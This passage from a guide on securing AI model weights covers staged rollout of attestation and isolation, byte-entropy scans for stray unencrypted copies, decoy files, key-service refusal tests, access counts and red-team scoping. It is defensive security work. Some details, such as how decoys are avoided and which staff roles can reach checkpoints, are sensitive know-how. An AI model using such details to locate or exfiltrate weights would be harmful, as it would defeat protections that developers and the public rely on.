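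4. **Put small, dangerous files behind attestation.** These include adapters, capable distilled models, and the sets of answers used to train them. A cap on outgoing data protects them poorly, and they fit on a single server, where current TEEs work best.
5. **Isolate inference, including 4-bit copies and versions without safety training.** Detailed public designs exist, and the code changes less often than research code does.
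6. **Isolate evaluation, fine-tuning and interpretability.** These have to wait for the approved templates and on-site tools described earlier.
7. **Isolate pretraining, on the next cluster.** The slowdown at full scale is still unknown, and changing the current cluster could interrupt a run in progress.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on securing weights, also starts with inference. It proposes small government pilot facilities that support inference but not pretraining. Besides testing the technology, these facilities could house a model found to be dangerous only after training.

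The main argument against leaving pretraining until last comes from Gekker and colleagues, who point out that training pipelines hold checkpoints that took months of computing to produce. The first three steps protect those checkpoints in storage, but administrators of the training servers can still read the weights from memory. A developer that expects its next model to pass the threshold should therefore protect pretraining before interpretability, and do without some research on that model for a while.

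RAND advises developers to finish the controls for one Security Level before paying for the next, except for controls that take years to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Developers can do that only if suitable buildings and chips already exist, so they need to order them before the seventh step.

### Searching for readable weights

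RAND's SL2 benchmark requires either a mechanism that prevents stray copies or regular searches for them. Converted files have new names and hashes, so the search has to examine file contents. A scanner can read a megabyte from the middle of every large file and flag those with uneven byte values. In properly encrypted data, all 256 byte values appear about equally often, but unencrypted weights are less even. In common 16-bit formats, one of the two bytes mostly records the number's sign and rough size, and it takes only a few values because most weights are small. Compressed files look random too, so the scanner should also flag any large random-looking file that has no key in the key service.

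The developer should test the scanner too. A tester can hide 50 unencrypted files from a worthless model in places where real copies end up, such as a cache folder, a backup, a crash dump and an evaluation server's local disk. If the scan finds 45 of them, it probably finds about 90 percent of real copies. If it also finds 18 real copies, there are probably about 18 / 0.9 = 20 in total, with two still missing. Real copies may be in less obvious places than the planted ones, so the true number could be higher.

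The test fails if it finds even one readable file that should have full protection. The search should include old backups and staff computers. RAND cites attackers who exploited backups of Uber's user data stored in a less secure environment, and the theft of a laptop holding the records of 17.5 million US veterans and military personnel.

### Planting marked decoys

A decoy is a fake copy that no employee has a reason to open. RAND suggests placing one on a poorly secured server and raising an alarm if anyone reads it, but notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective. Decoys should match the kinds of copies a developer has, such as evaluation copies, adapters and backups, and each can carry its own watermark.

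Decoys are better at catching intruders than at catching the engineers who work with the weights. If four of 40 similar files are decoys and an intruder copies five at random, the chance of taking at least one decoy is 43 percent. An insider who knows which files are decoys will avoid them all.

A decoy that nobody has touched for a year proves little, so the useful measurement is how long security staff take to respond when a tester opens one. A 500 GB copy moves over a 10-gigabit connection in under seven minutes. An alarm that staff first see the next morning may help an investigation but won't stop a theft.

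### Requesting keys and restoring checkpoints

The key service should refuse a request from any machine or program not on its list. A tester should try at least these:

- An ordinary server without a TEE.
- A genuine TEE running code that differs from an approved program by one line.
- A genuine TEE running a retired program.
- An old attestation, sent a second time.
- An approved program on a machine that the developer doesn't own.
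- A policy change submitted by a single administrator.

Any released key or accepted policy change is a failure. The tester should send the requests through the live policy, using the key to a decoy file, because a separate test policy may be stricter than the real one. The tester should also confirm that an approved machine gets the key at about the same time. Otherwise, the requests might have failed only because the service was down.

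The next test is to try restoring last week's checkpoint from a new account with the same permissions as a typical researcher. The tester then repeats the attempt as a storage administrator, a backup operator and an on-call engineer. In each role, the tester looks for a way to the weights through backups, disk snapshots and the evaluation cluster. If any of these accounts can load the weights outside an approved program, the protection has failed. If they can download only an encrypted file, it has held, though the developer should ask why they needed permission to download it.

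This test should also cover emergency accounts. Experts told RAND that some people, for example in operations or legal departments, may have "break glass" access to every encryption key, and that some of these departments are more vulnerable to attack. Permissions can also be broader than intended. In 2023, a misconfigured access token at Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations.

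The Apple case suggests testing one more role, that of an employee on the last day of work. The tester should try to send a file the size of an adapter to a personal account, then try to obtain keys after the employee's work account closes.

### Counting people with plaintext access

A count should include anyone who could read a copy without another person's approval. That covers administrators who could grant themselves permission, partner and contractor staff, people who can log in to an account that a program uses, and anyone who could get the file through an AI agent with wider permissions than their own. The developer should count people separately for each kind of copy, then give a total that counts each person once.

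For comparison, RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Outside those arrangements, nobody should have direct read access, so a plaintext count above zero fails SL3. Some experts RAND consulted thought weights could not be secure unless the total number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

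A reviewer should also add up the output allowances. RAND suggests holding total output to less than 1 percent of the model's size a year and, as an example, giving researchers 1 GB a month each, with at most 50 accounts. Those 50 accounts could take out 600 GB a year, more than a complete 4-bit copy of the example model. A single researcher could take out the 3.9 GB adapter in four months.

### Bringing in outside attackers

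RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a highly skilled, well-funded outside team to test the system. The team gets the system's design and code, employee credentials, and any further access it requests to test a particular part. SL4 adds attempts to get data out, starting from inside the protected server. Some are manual, and others use software that continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet.

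RAND also wants testers to attack each independent layer of security separately and to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. SL3 requires two such layers and SL4 requires four. For example, the developer might give testers full control of a host machine to see whether the TEE alone protects the weights, then assume the TEE has failed and see whether the network limits stop the weights from leaving.

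The developer should give the team the goal of obtaining any readable copy, and list the kinds of copy that count. If the contract mentions only the production model, the team could do its job well without ever looking at the evaluation cluster.

Nevo argues that commercial testers can't imitate the most capable states, and proposes quarterly exercises led by US agencies such as the National Security Agency, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insider credentials. Even four failed attacks in a year would be limited evidence that the defenses work, because four attacks that each had a 50 percent chance of success would all fail about 6 percent of the time.

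In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked specifications for top-tier AI red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Gekker and several coauthors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing, and they disclose that the recommendations could expand its market. Until common specifications exist, "passed a red-team exercise" can describe anything from a week of automated scanning to months of work by former intelligence officers.

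### Claims that prove little

| Claim | Why it proves little | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| All released weights are encrypted | It leaves out every other copy and the staff who can open the files | The number of people who can read each kind of copy |
| We use confidential computing | It may cover only inference, or only one cloud | The programs that can get a key to each kind of copy, and when someone last removed one |
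| We have never had a theft | Thefts can stay hidden for months | The time from a staged theft to the first human response |
| Outside experts tested our security | The contract may have excluded research and training systems | The scope, the access the testers had, and which copies they reached |
| Our facility is certified | The draft SL5 standard lets a company's own security chief certify it, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides real assurance | A certifier from outside the company |
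| Only staff who need access have it | A company can decide that 500 people need it | The count a year ago and the count now |
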